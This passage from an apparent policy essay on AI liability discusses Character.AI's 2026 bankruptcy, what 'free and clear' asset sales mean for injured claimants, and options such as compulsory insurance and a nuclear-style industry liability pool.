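Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026). Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

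Lawsuits were not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed legal costs but acknowledged that its business was unsustainable even without them. The case is poor evidence that liability destroys AI companies, though it shows what can happen to people with claims against a company that goes bankrupt.

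Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.ai's app, brand and AI models at an auction that ended in early December, bidding more than $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

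The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, a family that has sued over an earlier injury generally can't demand payment from the buyer. The family has to claim a share of the sale proceeds instead, after secured lenders and the lawyers running the bankruptcy are paid. The actual figures aren't known yet, but if $32 million were left for $80 million of ordinary claims, each creditor would get 40 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $5 million judgment would receive $2 million.

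Bankruptcy also automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. States can still enforce their consumer protection laws, but they can collect money only through the bankruptcy process. For people who haven't yet connected an injury to the chatbot, the money may be gone before they claim. They might have an argument against the buyer. In a 2016 case about General Motors' faulty ignition switches, a federal appeals court in New York held that a "free and clear" sale didn't bar certain claims by car owners who hadn't been properly notified of it. A court in Delaware wouldn't have to follow that decision.

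Claimants may do better by suing Google or the company's founders, whom the bankruptcy doesn't automatically protect. Google licensed the company's technology in 2024 and rehired the founders. It joined the settlement in *Garcia*, and the Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* names both founders as defendants. As with DuPont and the jaw implants, when the company that made the product fails, victims have a reason to pursue a richer company connected to it. They still have to prove that Google or the founders committed a wrong of their own.

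The buyer will be responsible for what it does with the app after the sale. More than 40 attorneys general have objected to the handling of users' data, and their conditions for a sale include proper age checks and limits on minors' conversations. The company says it won't transfer the accounts of users under 18, but to do that it must identify them correctly.

### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could make liability work better against companies with few assets by requiring them to buy liability insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums based on risk make a company pay for expected losses in advance. The start-up in the earlier example would pay at least $10 million a year for full cover without the safeguard and much less with it, so buying the safeguard for $3 million would save it money. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof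 company has few assets to protect and so has little reason to buy cover voluntarily.

Insurance can also weaken deterrence. If the premium doesn't depend on how careful a developer is, the insurer pays for the developer's carelessness. Cohen and Dehejia found that compulsory car insurance led to more traffic deaths, probably because insured drivers took less care. To preserve deterrence, an AI insurer would need to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge less for good ones, but it has very few past claims from which to learn which safeguards work.

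Insurers have become cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injuries and losses connected with generative AI. Two months earlier, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but Anthropic has warned its investors that such cover may not be enough for a catastrophe.

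A law requiring developers to buy insurance that nobody sells would effectively ban their products. That might be reasonable for a model that no informed insurer will cover at any price, but insurers can also refuse because they lack data. A legislature could start with a modest minimum, such as $500 million in coverage for developers of the most capable models, and raise it as the market grows. Weil's punitive damages would also require a change in the law in some states, including California, that don't let companies insure against them.

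### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when insurers could not cover the worst accident and companies would not build reactors without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. An operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs. This makes about $16 billion available in total, and operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further help for victims. In a serious accident, operators must give up many of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

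AI developers could set up a similar pool. If six of them each agreed to contribute up to $5 billion after a disaster, victims could draw on $30 billion even if the responsible company went bankrupt. Each developer would also have a financial reason to object when a rival ran a dangerous test, and would probably be better than an insurer at recognising one.

The pool would be unfair to careful developers unless it charged careless ones more, and it would leave out foreign companies and anyone running a modified open-weight model. The cap would also remove developers' financial reason to worry about losses above it. If a disaster caused $200 billion in damage and the pool held $30 billion, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $170 billion. Nuclear operators, whose liability is also capped, need a federal licence and must accept federal inspections, which limit how much danger they can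 create. American AI developers need no equivalent licence, so Congress would be giving them the same protection without the supervision unless it added inspections.
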